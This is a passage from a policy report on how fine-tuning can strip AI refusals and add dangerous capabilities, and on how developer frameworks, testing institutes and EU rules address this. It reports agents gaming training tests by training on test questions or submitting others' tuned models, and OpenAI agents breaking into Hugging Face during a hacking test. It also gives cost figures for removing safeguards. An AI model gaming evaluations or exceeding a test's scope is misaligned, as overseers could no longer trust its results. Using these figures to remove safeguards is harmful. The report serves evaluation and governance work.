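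| A skilled small group with downloaded weights | About $500 to strip the safeguards from Kimi K2.5; eight hours on one chip to improve a model's hacking; 17 hours on two chips to train a filtered model on biology text | The biology run's price of about $200 is an estimate; the hours are reported figures |
| A state | A computing budget in the millions of dollars, the nearest published figure | OpenAI assumed this figure for a well-funded attacker, and did not report what it spent |

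Every attacker in the table can afford to remove refusals, at least where a hosted service's screening fails, so an assessor can assume the refusals are gone whatever the attacker's budget. The budget matters much more for how much ability an attacker can add, and the evidence on that is thin. The hacking and biology experiments used small budgets, and only OpenAI's study, of those in the table, tried to imitate a rich attacker. No published experiment shows what a state could add to a frontier model.

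### The gap between testers and attackers

Whatever budget testers choose, they may use it less well than an attacker would. To address this, METR (2024) published guidelines for measuring the ability an attacker could reach with "plausible amounts of post-training enhancement". Testers start by giving the model good tools and basic fine-tuning. They then practise on one set of tasks, study why the model fails, and take the final score from a separate set.

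Testers should treat a failure according to its cause. METR calls a failure spurious if a small fix would remove it everywhere, such as a bug that cuts off the instructions. Refusals are also spurious, because a little fine-tuning removes them. Testers must fix spurious failures or count the attempt as a success. Real failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea, have no obvious remedy. Testers should try to train them away on the practice tasks, but can leave them uncorrected in the final test. METR also describes tradeoffs, where a fix helps on some tasks and hurts on others. For example, an agent may check its work so carefully that it runs out of budget.

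Under METR's guidelines, testers can stop once they have dealt with the spurious failures and with either all the major types of remaining failure or, if new types keep appearing, the five most important. They then declare that they know of no easy way to improve the results dramatically, and that their safety margin is large enough. METR accepts that another team trying 100 strategies might find one that yields a large gain within a week. That is a reasonable standard for a hosted model, but a weak one for open weights, which far more than 100 people may try to improve. METR described the guidelines as informed guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation with them.

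To see how large a safety margin should be, METR (2024) tested versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks. OpenAI's own post-training had raised the success rate from about 5% to about 30%. METR then added better tools and prompts, and trained a second model to choose among possible actions. This raised the rate to 38%, but the gain wasn't statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to improve a model dramatically once someone has competently tuned it for such work.

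A developer could use a result like this to set a margin m, and treat the model as dangerous whenever

ĉ(B) + m ≥ τ

where ĉ(B) is the best score the testers reached and τ is the score that marks the capability threshold. Eight points would be too small a value for m. Each of METR's two scores had an error of about six points either way, so if the errors were independent, the true gain could have been anything from zero to about 16 points. A cautious developer would use the 16. Even that might be too low for an open-weight model, because METR could use only the supervised fine-tuning that OpenAI sold, and thought that full access to the weights might produce much stronger results. The tasks weren't chosen for danger either, and a developer's ordinary post-training may leave more room for improvement in dangerous subjects.

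AISI cites research in which elicitation improved models as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation would have. Bengio and colleagues report that the computation used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, a twentyfold increase takes nearly two years. A developer that did no elicitation and relied on a safety margin alone would therefore have to apply its strongest safeguards about two years early, which usually costs more than doing the elicitation.

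AISI's protocol is meant to make that work more consistent. Its checklist asks researchers to choose a proper baseline, run a pilot study, keep test questions out of the training data, and share methods that failed as well as those that worked. But the techniques it lists as examples (prompting, tools, choosing among several answers, and arranging models into agents) don't change the model's weights, so a tester who used only those would learn little about what an attacker could do by fine-tuning.

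### How budgets grow after release

An attacker with a fixed budget can do more over time if costs fall. If the cost of a given result halves every d months, the same budget buys 2^(t/d) times as much t months after release as it did at release.

In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, February 2026), Anson Ho guesses that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls about tenfold a year. That makes d about 3.6 months (12 ÷ log₂ 10). His 80% interval runs from twofold to fiftyfold. The table applies these rates to an attacker who has $1,000 and wants to bring model Y to its threshold, a task that costs $50,000 at release.

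| Yearly fall in cost | d | What $1,000 is worth after a year, at release prices | Time until $1,000 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 12 months | $2,000 | 5.6 years |
| 10 times | 3.6 months | $10,000 | 20 months |
| 50 times | 2.1 months | $50,000 | 12 months |

Other estimates are no more certain. *The Closing Window* (2026) puts algorithmic progress at 3 to 60 times a year. The top figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which forecasts about 20 times for the following year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects slower estimates, with halving times of six to eight months. The rate may also have changed since. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the prediction error of OpenAI's base models has fallen about seven times faster since early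 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. That could reflect larger training runs as well as better methods, and attackers benefit from OpenAI's methods only once those methods spread.

These figures, like the threefold yearly estimate above, mainly describe training from scratch and may not apply to fine-tuning. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that much of the measured progress depends on using a lot of computation, so an attacker with a small budget may gain less. But Ho thinks better data explains much of the progress, and a fine-tuner can use better data too.

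The formula also assumes that every part of the cost falls. Suppose that, of the $50,000 needed for model Y, $40,000 pays for data and expert time and $10,000 pays for computation. If only computation gets ten times cheaper in a year, the total falls to $41,000. If everything does, it falls to $5,000. A developer who expects expertise to remain scarce can therefore justify a much smaller allowance for growth.

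A developer that keeps the weights can correct a bad forecast. Redwood Research recommends repeating the tests as fine-tuning methods improve, and closing or restricting the service if the model becomes too dangerous. Under the version of Anthropic's policy that METR reviewed, six months of accumulated methods is a reason to consider retesting a model. At Ho's central rate, a fixed sum buys about three times as much after six months, so a hosted model needs a margin for roughly a threefold increase in the attacker's budget.

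With open weights, the first assessment has to cover the whole period in which attackers might want the model. At the same rate of progress, an attacker two years from now could do with $1,000 what takes $100,000 today. To allow for that, the developer would have to test with $100,000, and at that budget model Y scores 72% and fails. Redwood Research doubts that any group of testers can stand in for the entire machine-learning research community, which will keep improving its methods after the release.

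Publishing a model's weights may add to the danger mostly in the first few years. If training from scratch gets ten times cheaper each year, a model like gpt-oss, whose original training would cost about $4.2 million at $2 per chip-hour, would cost $42,000 to reproduce two years later. An attacker with that much money and the necessary know-how would no longer need the published weights. Attackers may also prefer newer open models. The marginal risk from publishing the weights would then shrink, but the absolute risk would remain because the dangerous ability becomes cheap either way.

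### When AI agents do the fine-tuning

The expert time in a budget could also become cheaper if AI agents can do the work. Rank and colleagues gave agents a small pre-trained model, a test on which to raise its score, one H100 chip and ten hours, but no starter code or training data. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 raised a Google model with 4 billion weights from 0% to 37% on a programming test. The agent's first training attempt ran out of time, so it cut the amount of data and tried again. The run cost $4.62 for the agent's own computation, plus up to $30 for chip rental.

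Across seven harmless tests, the untuned models averaged 7.5%. Tuning by Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, raised the average to 9.9%, and tuning by Claude Opus 4.6 raised it to 23.2%. The versions tuned by the models' developers averaged 51.1%. Putting a few worked examples in the prompt brought the untuned models to 18.1% without any training, which makes the early gains less impressive. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports further progress, with 36.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 39.0% for a team of agents built on GLM-5.2, whose weights anyone can download.

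An attacker usually wants a model to have one narrow skill, and agents are best at training narrow skills. Models trained by the *TrainExplorer* agents scored 92% on a test of calling software functions correctly, against 85% for the developers' versions. On competition mathematics they scored only 11%, against 29% for the developers' versions. Both papers used models with at most 4 billion weights and tests that a computer can grade, so the results don't show that an agent could teach a large model to help with laboratory work. Rank and colleagues also caught some agents cheating by training on the test questions, and others by submitting a model that somebody else had already tuned. A novice who couldn't check the result might end up with a useless model that had a high score.

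AI agents seem likely to replace the need for machine-learning skill before they replace the need for domain knowledge. That would give a lone novice with downloaded weights some of the abilities of a small, skilled group, especially in computer security, where success is easy to check. Threat models that assume novices can't fine-tune will need revising first.

Developers can use the same agents to search for dangerous versions of their own models. A run on a small model costs tens of dollars, so they could try hundreds of combinations of data and settings before release and measure the results at several budgets. The developer of a hosted model can repeat the search whenever a better agent appears. A developer that published weights in September 2025 could have searched with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but attackers can now work on the same weights with agents that score about four times as high.

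## What do developers' safety frameworks commit to, and what do they do?

In December 2023, OpenAI promised to fine-tune its own models for misuse and test the results. In April 2025 it rewrote this policy, the Preparedness Framework, which now mentions fine-tuning only as an example of how OpenAI would test a model whose weights it planned to publish. A former OpenAI safety researcher criticized the change. Other developers have made their own promises, but OpenAI's two versions are the clearest example of what a company gives up and gains when it no longer considers fine-tuning for every model.

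### The promise of 2023

In the first (beta) version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) reasoned that fine-tuning or tailored prompts might reveal more of a model's ability in an area such as hacking than a general test would. To measure the "worst known case", it committed to testing "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector", with no safeguards in place, as well as base models with carefully written prompts. OpenAI planned to test before, during and after training, including whenever a model's effective compute (computation adjusted for better algorithms) more than doubled.

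The word "known" limited the promise to attacks OpenAI had thought of. OpenAI also set no fine-tuning budget, so an hour of training on a few hundred examples would have satisfied the wording just as well as the attack OpenAI later simulated for gpt-oss, which assumed a budget in the millions of dollars.

OpenAI planned to rate each model twice in every risk category, with and without safeguards, on a scale from low to critical. Only the rating with safeguards decided whether the company could deploy the model, and it had to be medium or lower. The rating without safeguards determined how well OpenAI had to protect the weights from theft, and it guided the work on safeguards. So a model could rate high after training on biology and still be released if it rated medium with its refusals working.

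Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety commitments, called this approach to misuse "deeply confused" in his April 2025 review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. He pointed out that safeguards usually work when a tester simply asks a dangerous question, but users can get around them. The 2023 policy required OpenAI to look for the worst version of a model, then allowed it to base its release decision on a much better-behaved version.

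### What changed in April 2025

Under version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), testers try to approximate everything that the attacker in the company's threat model could get out of a model. They use the most capable settings, the best available tools and a version that almost never refuses the test questions, which may have to be trained separately. OpenAI adjusts this effort to the access it expects attackers to have, for example by "doing finetuning if the weights will be released".

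| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Version tested for dangerous ability | The base model with tailored prompts, and versions tuned for each misuse | A version that almost never refuses, with the best settings and tools |
| Fine-tuning for a particular misuse | Promised for every tracked risk | An example of what testers would do if OpenAI planned to release the weights |
| What decides deployment | The rating with safeguards in place | Ability without refusals, then a judgment on whether the safeguards are sufficient |
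| What prompts new tests | More than a doubling of effective compute, or a major algorithmic advance | A new frontier model, an unexpected jump in ability, or a major change in how people can use an existing model |

OpenAI had moved to counting fine-tuning for models whose weights it releases, and judging other models by something close to their helpful-only versions. For deployment decisions, this is stricter than the 2023 rule, because a model can no longer pass just by refusing the test questions. If a model reaches the High threshold without refusals, OpenAI has to argue that its safeguards will hold up against people trying to defeat them. Stein-Perlman thought this corrected the old confusion about misuse.

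For hosted models, though, OpenAI dropped the explicit promise to train a version for each misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, the former safety researcher, accused the company on X of "quietly reducing" its commitments, because it no longer had to test models after tuning them. He also said he was glad overall that OpenAI had updated the framework. The word "quietly" seems fair, because OpenAI's list of changes described the new passage on elicitation as providing "more detail".

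OpenAI doesn't seem to have replied to Adler in public. The new framework does give a general reason for quicker tests, which is that evaluations had to keep up with more frequent releases of improved models. Training separate versions of every model for biology, hacking and so on would slow each release. The gpt-oss study later gave this position some support, since training on biology and hacking added little capability. But the study covered only one model, and OpenAI had to do the training to learn this.

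### Where the narrower rule leaves gaps

The 2025 rule depends on the access OpenAI expects attackers to have, and a theft is harder to anticipate than a product launch. OpenAI deals with theft separately, by requiring stronger security for any model that reaches High. But whether a model reaches High depends on how OpenAI tests it.

Suppose the High threshold is a score of 60% on some test, and a hosted model scores 55% with its refusals removed and 65% after training on the dangerous subject. Under the 2023 wording, OpenAI would have counted the 65% when deciding how closely to guard the weights. Under the 2025 wording, it could test only the model with refusals removed, rate it below High and guard the weights less closely. Someone who stole the weights could then do the training that OpenAI had skipped.

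OpenAI partly addresses this by treating any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, and it says that it takes this uncertainty into account. A cautious assessor might therefore treat 55% as above the threshold. Stein-Perlman objected that such tests are meant to find an upper bound, and that OpenAI could get one by adding a safety buffer to allow for better elicitation. The framework didn't mention a buffer, so nobody outside the company can tell whether 55% would count as safe.

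Hosted fine-tuning falls between the two kinds of access. OpenAI lists "enabling finetuning", along with releasing the weights, among the changes that can bring an existing model back under its framework. A change does so only if the company's existing report on the model's capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably applies as a result. When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group decides.

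If a model is at High and OpenAI's case for its safety relies on refusals, letting customers fine-tune it would undermine that case. It's less clear whether OpenAI would reassess a model below High. OpenAI has already tested a version that doesn't refuse, so it might reasonably say that removing refusals changes nothing, but customers may also add abilities that the earlier tests didn't measure. Even if OpenAI reassesses the model, the framework doesn't explicitly require testers to fine-tune it for misuse. The principle of matching tests to access suggests that they should, but the only example is about released weights.

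A footnote widens the gap slightly. Models that OpenAI distills, fine-tunes or compresses from a model below High ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that their ability has increased significantly. This is sensible for the company's own minor variants, but it would be a weak rule for thousands of customers' models, because nobody would have reason to suspect a tuned copy without testing it or at least looking at its training data. The footnote covers models that "we" fine-tune, and OpenAI doesn't explain whether that includes the training it runs on a customer's behalf.

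### How other developers word the commitment

In version 2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, introduced in October 2024 and since replaced by version 3, Anthropic told its testers to assume that attackers might steal the weights. A hosted model therefore wasn't exempt from scrutiny just because outsiders couldn't officially modify it. Microsoft and Google DeepMind also have general rules on elicitation, whereas the framework Z.AI wrote with Concordia AI is specifically about open weights.

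| Policy | Is fine-tuning named? | For which models? | How much effort? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2 (2024) | Yes, with tools and expert prompting, among a realistic attacker's resources | Hosted models too, since theft is assumed possible | At minimum, basic tuning to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less |
| Microsoft (February 2025) | Yes, including tuning for the capability under test | Models assessed for the dangers it tracks | In line with the resources of the attackers in its threat models |
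| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Not in its list of aids, which has scaffolding, inference compute and "other augmentations" | No distinction by access in that list | No fine-tuning budget in that list |
| Z.AI and Concordia AI (November 2026) | Yes, as adversarial fine-tuning | Open-weight models, before release | Enough to stand in for a well-resourced attacker |

Anthropic required its testers to consider what a realistic attacker could gain from fine-tuning, but the only training they had to do was the basic kind that produces a helpful-only version. Microsoft's wording is closest to OpenAI's original promise, but it offers prompting and tools as alternatives to fine-tuning, so a tester could comply without changing any weights. Google DeepMind's "other augmentations" could include fine-tuning, but the phrase is too vague for an outsider to show that the company broke its word by leaving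 fine-tuning out.

None of these rules specifies how many dollars, examples or hours of training the testers must use. An auditor could confirm that a company did some fine-tuning but would struggle to prove it did too little.

### What testers have done

When OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, five months after making its promise, it said that it had tested the model both before and after safety training, "using custom fine-tuning and prompts" to draw out its abilities. But Stein-Perlman wrote that OpenAI had ignored the part of the promise about fine-tuned versions. Both statements could be true, because the custom fine-tuning may only have taught an early version of GPT-4o to follow instructions, whereas OpenAI had promised to tune a version for each kind of misuse. OpenAI's description is too short to show which kind of fine-tuning it did, and it should have reported more clearly on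 such a specific commitment.

Anthropic also used fine-tuning in the 2024 tests of Claude 3 that Greenblatt and colleagues criticized. Of the tests in the table, only those of gpt-oss clearly included training on dangerous subjects.

| Model | Access | Version tested for dangerous ability | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | Hosted | Versions from before and after safety training, with custom fine-tuning | To draw out more of the model's ability |
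| gpt-oss (2025) | Open-weight | A helpful-only version, and versions trained on biology and hacking | Attackers could train the downloaded weights in the same way |
| Inkling (2026) | Open-weight | A version tuned to comply with harmful requests | To find the worst-case capabilities |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Hosted | In biology, a version that could refuse, with each refusal counted as a success | Refusals would otherwise make the model look less able than it is |

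A developer can account for refusals without training them away, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that Astra's safety training makes it refuse some test questions that have both harmless and dangerous uses. OpenAI detects those refusals and scores them as if the model had succeeded.

Suppose a model taking a 100-question test refuses 30 questions, answers 50 correctly and gets 20 wrong. Its adjusted score, which counts refusals as correct, is 80%. If a helpful-only version gave the same answers to the 70 questions the original attempted, it would score between 50% and 80%, depending on the other 30. The adjusted score is therefore a cautious estimate of what removing refusals would reveal, but fine-tuning could raise the score further. If training on the subject taught the model to answer half of the 20 questions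 it had got wrong, its score could reach 90%.

The method takes few resources, and when a model refuses, it overstates the model's ability, which is safer than understating it. But it makes successive models hard to compare, because a model can score higher by refusing more. Astra refused more often than earlier models on some of the biology tests, and its adjusted scores jumped. OpenAI attributed most of the increase to safety training, not to greater ability. Testing a helpful-only version would have removed much of the doubt about the cause.

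OpenAI is more thorough about prompt-based attacks. For Astra, it reports how well the model withstands attackers who adapt over several turns of conversation, for different numbers of attempts. The model passes at n attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the model would withstand a single attempt 99% of the time but 100 attempts only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). OpenAI runs these tests without the classifiers that protect the product, to measure the model's own resistance.

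Assessors need the same kind of curve for fine-tuning. It would cost far more to produce, since each point requires a training run instead of another conversation. But the prompt tests show that OpenAI already accepts that a safety result means little until the reader knows how hard the attacker tried.

### Why the open-weight test has to be more exact

A developer unsure whether a hosted model has reached a threshold can assume that it has and apply the stronger safeguards. OpenAI has done this with some models when it couldn't rule out that they had reached a new threshold. Once the safeguards are applied, measuring the model's ability more exactly would change little, so assuming the threshold has been reached is a reasonable and often cheaper substitute for task-specific fine-tuning.

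Assuming that a model is High doesn't work well for open weights. OpenAI gives three examples of how it might show that malicious users won't cause severe harm with a High model: the model may reliably refuse to help, monitoring may catch misuse in time, or only trusted people may have access. None of these holds once anyone can download the weights, so OpenAI would have great difficulty justifying the release of an open-weight model that it assumed was High. It therefore had a strong reason to find out whether gpt-oss was High, and an equally strong commercial reason to hope that it wasn't.

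The framework leaves one other route to release. If another developer deploys a High model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, provided that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI must also announce the change, remain more protective than the other developer, and share information to prove that it is. What counts as more protective is fairly clear for a hosted model. If both models are open-weight, better refusals would hardly count, because cheap fine-tuning could remove them from both. OpenAI would have to show that its model was harder to make dangerous, perhaps because of what it had left out of the training data.

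### The documents of 2026

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how the company meets new laws in California and the European Union. Its definition of systemic risk includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, whereas the older Preparedness Framework is about thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. The new policy doesn't mention fine-tuning, although its lower threshold for harm might be a reason to pay more attention to modified models.

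The closest it comes is a rule that OpenAI will update the safety report on a model subject to the EU's AI Act if it has reason to think that its case for accepting the risk no longer holds, for example because "further post-training" has materially changed the model's capabilities. That phrase most naturally means OpenAI's own training. The company also reviews the reports on its most capable models every six months, but considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed. Read literally, this exception could excuse OpenAI from updating a report when outsiders discover a much better way to fine-tune, since the model itself wouldn't have changed. Under the Preparedness Framework, by contrast, OpenAI commits to watching for new elicitation techniques and reassessing its tests as needed.

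The new document is an improvement on one point, because OpenAI now says it applies "appropriate safety margins" when deciding whether to accept a risk. This partly answers Stein-Perlman's complaint about the missing buffer, but OpenAI gives no figure, so readers still can't tell whether the margin is large enough to cover what fine-tuning might add. The older policy, the Preparedness Framework, remains in force, and OpenAI (2026) called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks when announcing the new document.

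In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra might reach Critical in cybersecurity, the highest threshold in OpenAI's safety framework. The company then said it was rewriting the framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), most of the existing document dates from 2023. That may be true of the thresholds, but the wording on fine-tuning is from 2025.

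The plans OpenAI has announced so far are mainly about what its models might do during training and testing. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes stronger isolation for the company's research computers, wider monitoring and more demanding alignment tests, and says the new framework will bring them together. It doesn't discuss fine-tuning by outsiders, but tighter security would reduce that risk indirectly, because a thief has to obtain the weights before fine-tuning them. For example, OpenAI now encrypts the saved copies of Astra.

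In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its safety framework before any of its models reached Critical, and that it would halt further development until it had specified safeguards adequate for that level. In August 2026, it paused reinforcement training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, set out safeguards for Astra and confirmed that the model was Critical. Two days later, OpenAI released the model without having updated the framework.

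OpenAI had already rated Astra's hacking ability Critical, the framework's highest level, so a fine-tuning test could not have raised that rating. It could have raised the model's biology rating, which was High, by showing that training the model on biology could take it from helping novices make known threats to helping experts create new ones. The 2025 wording did not explicitly require OpenAI to check this, because the company wasn't releasing the weights.

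OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September that it was working on a framework for the safety evidence it should have before continuing a major training run. It may have meant the new Preparedness Framework or a separate document. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a replacement by early December 2026, so the sentence about "doing finetuning if the weights will be released" is still its rule.

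## What do government testers and laws ask for?

OpenAI could narrow its promise to test models by fine-tuning them for misuse because the promise was voluntary. Under its rules, the European Union now expects developers that sell advanced models there to test each model at least as hard as the people likely to misuse it would, which for an open-weight model usually means fine-tuning it. No American law in force clearly requires this. The UK's testing institute recommends fine-tuning when testing open-weight models, but government testers have mostly published results for these models as released.

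### What the testing institutes do

UK AISI explains in its advice on open-weight models that auditors who can only prompt a model can't assess what happens when somebody modifies it. It favors giving auditors full access to the weights, so they can fine-tune the model adversarially and measure its worst-case capabilities.

The institute's own research supports this advice. At the end of 2025, UK AISI announced a paper on the limits of defending hosted fine-tuning services against malicious customers. It also helped produce *Deep Ignorance*, which it summarised as showing that filtering training data can resist adversarial fine-tuning ten times better than defenses added later. But filtering may work less well for some kinds of model. In October 2026, UK AISI reported that filtering was an effective and selective safeguard for open-weight protein models, but that fine-tuning could still undo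 the protection.

The institute's published tests of open-weight models have been less demanding than its advice. It tested the hacking ability of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro without tuning either model. For a study of fraud and cybercrime, it tested 14 models, including "uncensored" open-weight ones. According to MLex's *UK testing finds text-based AI models offer little help for fraud, cybercrime* (2026), the models gave little practical help with fraud, but the uncensored ones posed a higher risk than closed models with guardrails. Testing uncensored models takes little work, and it is realistic because criminals can download them too. But it shows only what other people have already made from a model, which may be much less dangerous than the worst they could make.

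CAISI, the American institute within the standards agency NIST, evaluated DeepSeek's models in 2025. According to NIST, the evaluation compared their performance, cost, security and adoption with those of American models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), completed 22 days after the model's release, summarises which kinds of dangerous help the model's safeguards allowed and which they blocked. For an open-weight model, the help it gives is better evidence of danger than the requests it blocks, since attackers can easily remove refusals.

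In a joint test, British and American institutes compared Kimi K3 with closed American models after disabling those models' system-level safeguards, TechInformed reports. These safeguards are filters around a model, so disabling them leaves the model's own refusals in place, and the institutes weren't necessarily testing helpful-only versions. Disabling the safeguards made the comparison of hacking ability fairer, but it also made the closed models look more dangerous than the versions customers can use. Because of the way K3 was hosted, the institutes could run only some of their tests, and their overall estimate of its ability relied on a single benchmark. Moonshot has since published the weights, so the institutes could now fine-tune K3 without anyone's permission, but the results would come too late to affect the release.

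Testers of a closed model depend on the access its developer allows, which can range from sending prompts to reading the model's internal activity and fine-tuning it. Deeper access makes the results more accurate but creates more opportunities to steal the weights. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described giving government testers versions of models with some safeguards removed, but neither described letting the testers fine-tune a frontier model.

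### NIST's unfinished guidance

American guidance came close to making fine-tuning a normal part of testing. In January 2025, the U.S. AI Safety Institute, renamed CAISI later that year, published voluntary guidelines for developers in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1).

The draft applies to models that show dangerous abilities or that somebody "could easily" modify to show them, even if the developer has added safeguards. It doesn't define "easily", but fine-tuning on ten examples for a few dollars would presumably qualify.

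Testers should try to get the highest score they can by improving prompts and software tools, fine-tuning or other means. If an attacker could put in more effort or resources, the testers should allow for the difference when they interpret the result. Suppose that testers spend $10,000 on model Y, the invented model with a 60% danger threshold, and reach 45%. If they are worried about attackers with $100,000, they have to estimate how much the other $90,000 could raise the score before they report that Y is below the threshold.

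The draft also suggests a safety margin for what attackers may learn about augmenting a model after release. For chemical and biological weapons, it describes three kinds of non-state attacker: an organised violent group, an individual with advanced scientific training, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise. Under the draft, testers should consider whether each could fine-tune a model on private data or obtain stolen weights. These profiles are a practical way to choose a fine-tuning budget, although the draft doesn't specify how much money to assume for each.

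The original developer is responsible for most of the work. Companies that adapt a model should manage the risks of their own version, starting from information the developer provides. The institute also advises developers to consider when it is appropriate to offer fine-tuning through a hosted service.

According to NIST, the January draft took account of comments from more than 70 experts on a July 2024 version. The draft relied partly on an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked within days of the draft's publication. NIST doesn't appear to have issued a final version or a direct replacement. It lists a later document in the same series, AI 800-4, but that document covers monitoring AI systems after deployment, when it is too late to keep open weights private.

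### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate those models and reduce the risks, including when they publish the weights. It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers can show that they comply by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025, but a company that doesn't use the Code has to show that its alternative is adequate, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

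Signatories must use state-of-the-art methods to draw out a model's abilities. Their testers must be at least as good at this as the "misuse actors" in each scenario they assess. Fine-tuning appears only as an example of a method, along with prompting, tools and extra computation. But if a company plans to publish a model's weights, and its scenario involves a group that could fine-tune them, tests that use only prompts don't meet the standard. If the model will stay on the company's servers and customers can't fine-tune it, the company can argue that the relevant attackers can't either, unless they might steal the weights.

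The Code doesn't specify a fine-tuning budget, but it requires signatories to protect unreleased weights from groups comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. A group with that much money could presumably afford a few thousand more to fine-tune the weights it stole. A company could reasonably assume the same group of attackers in its fine-tuning tests, though the Code doesn't require this.

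Before putting a model on the market, the company must also send a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these rules. The report must include a comparison of the model's risks with safeguards in place and its risks when "fully elicited". For an open-weight model, this is close to comparing R(M), the risk as released, with R(M, B), the worst risk that somebody can reach within a budget. Officials could see from the report how far the two differ, but the public may not be able to, because companies have to publish only a summary, and only when that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

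Safeguards must withstand adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks, and the company must consider how it will distribute the model. Training an open-weight model to refuse could hardly meet this standard by itself. The company would have to rely on something else, such as filtering the training data, limiting access at first, or showing that the model isn't dangerous even without refusals.

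The Code, by Samwald and colleagues, is more specific about access for evaluators than about fine-tuning. It says both internal and external teams should get the model version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only version "if it exists", and technical access where appropriate, including to gradients, the numbers that determine how training adjusts the weights. It suggests that at least 20 business days is enough for most evaluations. Companies must also use independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or they can't find anyone qualified.

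These rules could still leave an evaluator unable to fine-tune. A company can argue that access to gradients isn't appropriate for a given test, and it can provide a helpful-only version through an interface that accepts only prompts. The UK institute's experiments showed that training can reveal abilities that don't appear when evaluators prompt a helpful-only version. The duty to match realistic attackers should make companies do that training themselves, but outside evaluators may have no way to repeat it.

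The Code handles changes after release better than OpenAI's 2026 governance framework does. A signatory must update its report if new developments suggest that its assessment was materially inaccurate, which could include outsiders finding a much better way to fine-tune the model. The Code also requires a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation, later improvements in capability and the failure of safeguards, but it lets each company set the size of that margin.

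Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that break the underlying rules. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes the AI Office as relying mainly on technical discussions with companies and expecting to use its formal powers when those discussions aren't enough. Outsiders can't tell how much fine-tuning the AI Office thinks a company must do to match an attacker until it publishes a decision on the matter.

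### The one-third rule

The Code applies to the original provider. Somebody who fine-tunes another company's model may become a provider too, but only if the change is large. In July 2025, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) proposed a test based on computation. If C is the computation that trained the original model and F is the computation used to modify it, the modifier normally becomes a provider when

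F > C/3

If the modifier can't find out or estimate C for a model with systemic risk, the limit is instead a third of the 10²⁵ threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A modifier that exceeds the limit with such a model must assess and reduce the systemic risks of the new version, but its paperwork need only cover the modification.

The Commission chose a relative threshold because the same amount of extra training takes more computation on a larger model. It reasoned that a modification above that threshold would change the risk in ways the original provider couldn't reasonably foresee. That seems right, but a modification that uses very little computation can still be dangerous.

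Two of the attacks described earlier used far less than a third of the computation that trained the original model. By one estimate, the computation to train GPT-4 cost $50 million, a third of which is about $17 million. Zhan and colleagues removed most of its refusals for under $245. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on 550 billion tokens, and the biology attack used 305 million. For a model of fixed size, computation is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so the attack would have needed to be about 600 times as large to reach a third. Even the rich attacker OpenAI imagined for gpt-oss might not have reached a third, which would be around $1.4 million of computation at $2 per chip-hour.

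The one-third threshold may be flexible. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, explains that the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The threshold is only an indication, and other facts could show that a change was significant. On that reading, somebody who used little computation to turn a harmless model into a dangerous one could become its provider. But the Commission's FAQ says that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original computation, and that most fine-tuning will fall below this level. Neither document is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

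In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg propose combining a computation threshold with a check on whether the modification creates or increases risk. This would catch more of the dangerous versions, but a company would have to run some tests to find out whether the rule applied to it. Regulators could also compare a model's answers or scores before and after modification. Nobody has established how large a difference should count, and a model that has changed only on questions about weapons might score almost the same on a general test.

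With hosted fine-tuning, it is less clear who modified the model, because the customer and the developer both take part. The Commission has suggested that control of the weights may be an important factor in deciding this. If the developer counts as the modifier, the tuned copy remains part of the developer's model, and its duty to assess the risks continues. If the customer does, the one-third rule applies, and hardly any customer would reach the threshold.

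### Legislation in the United States

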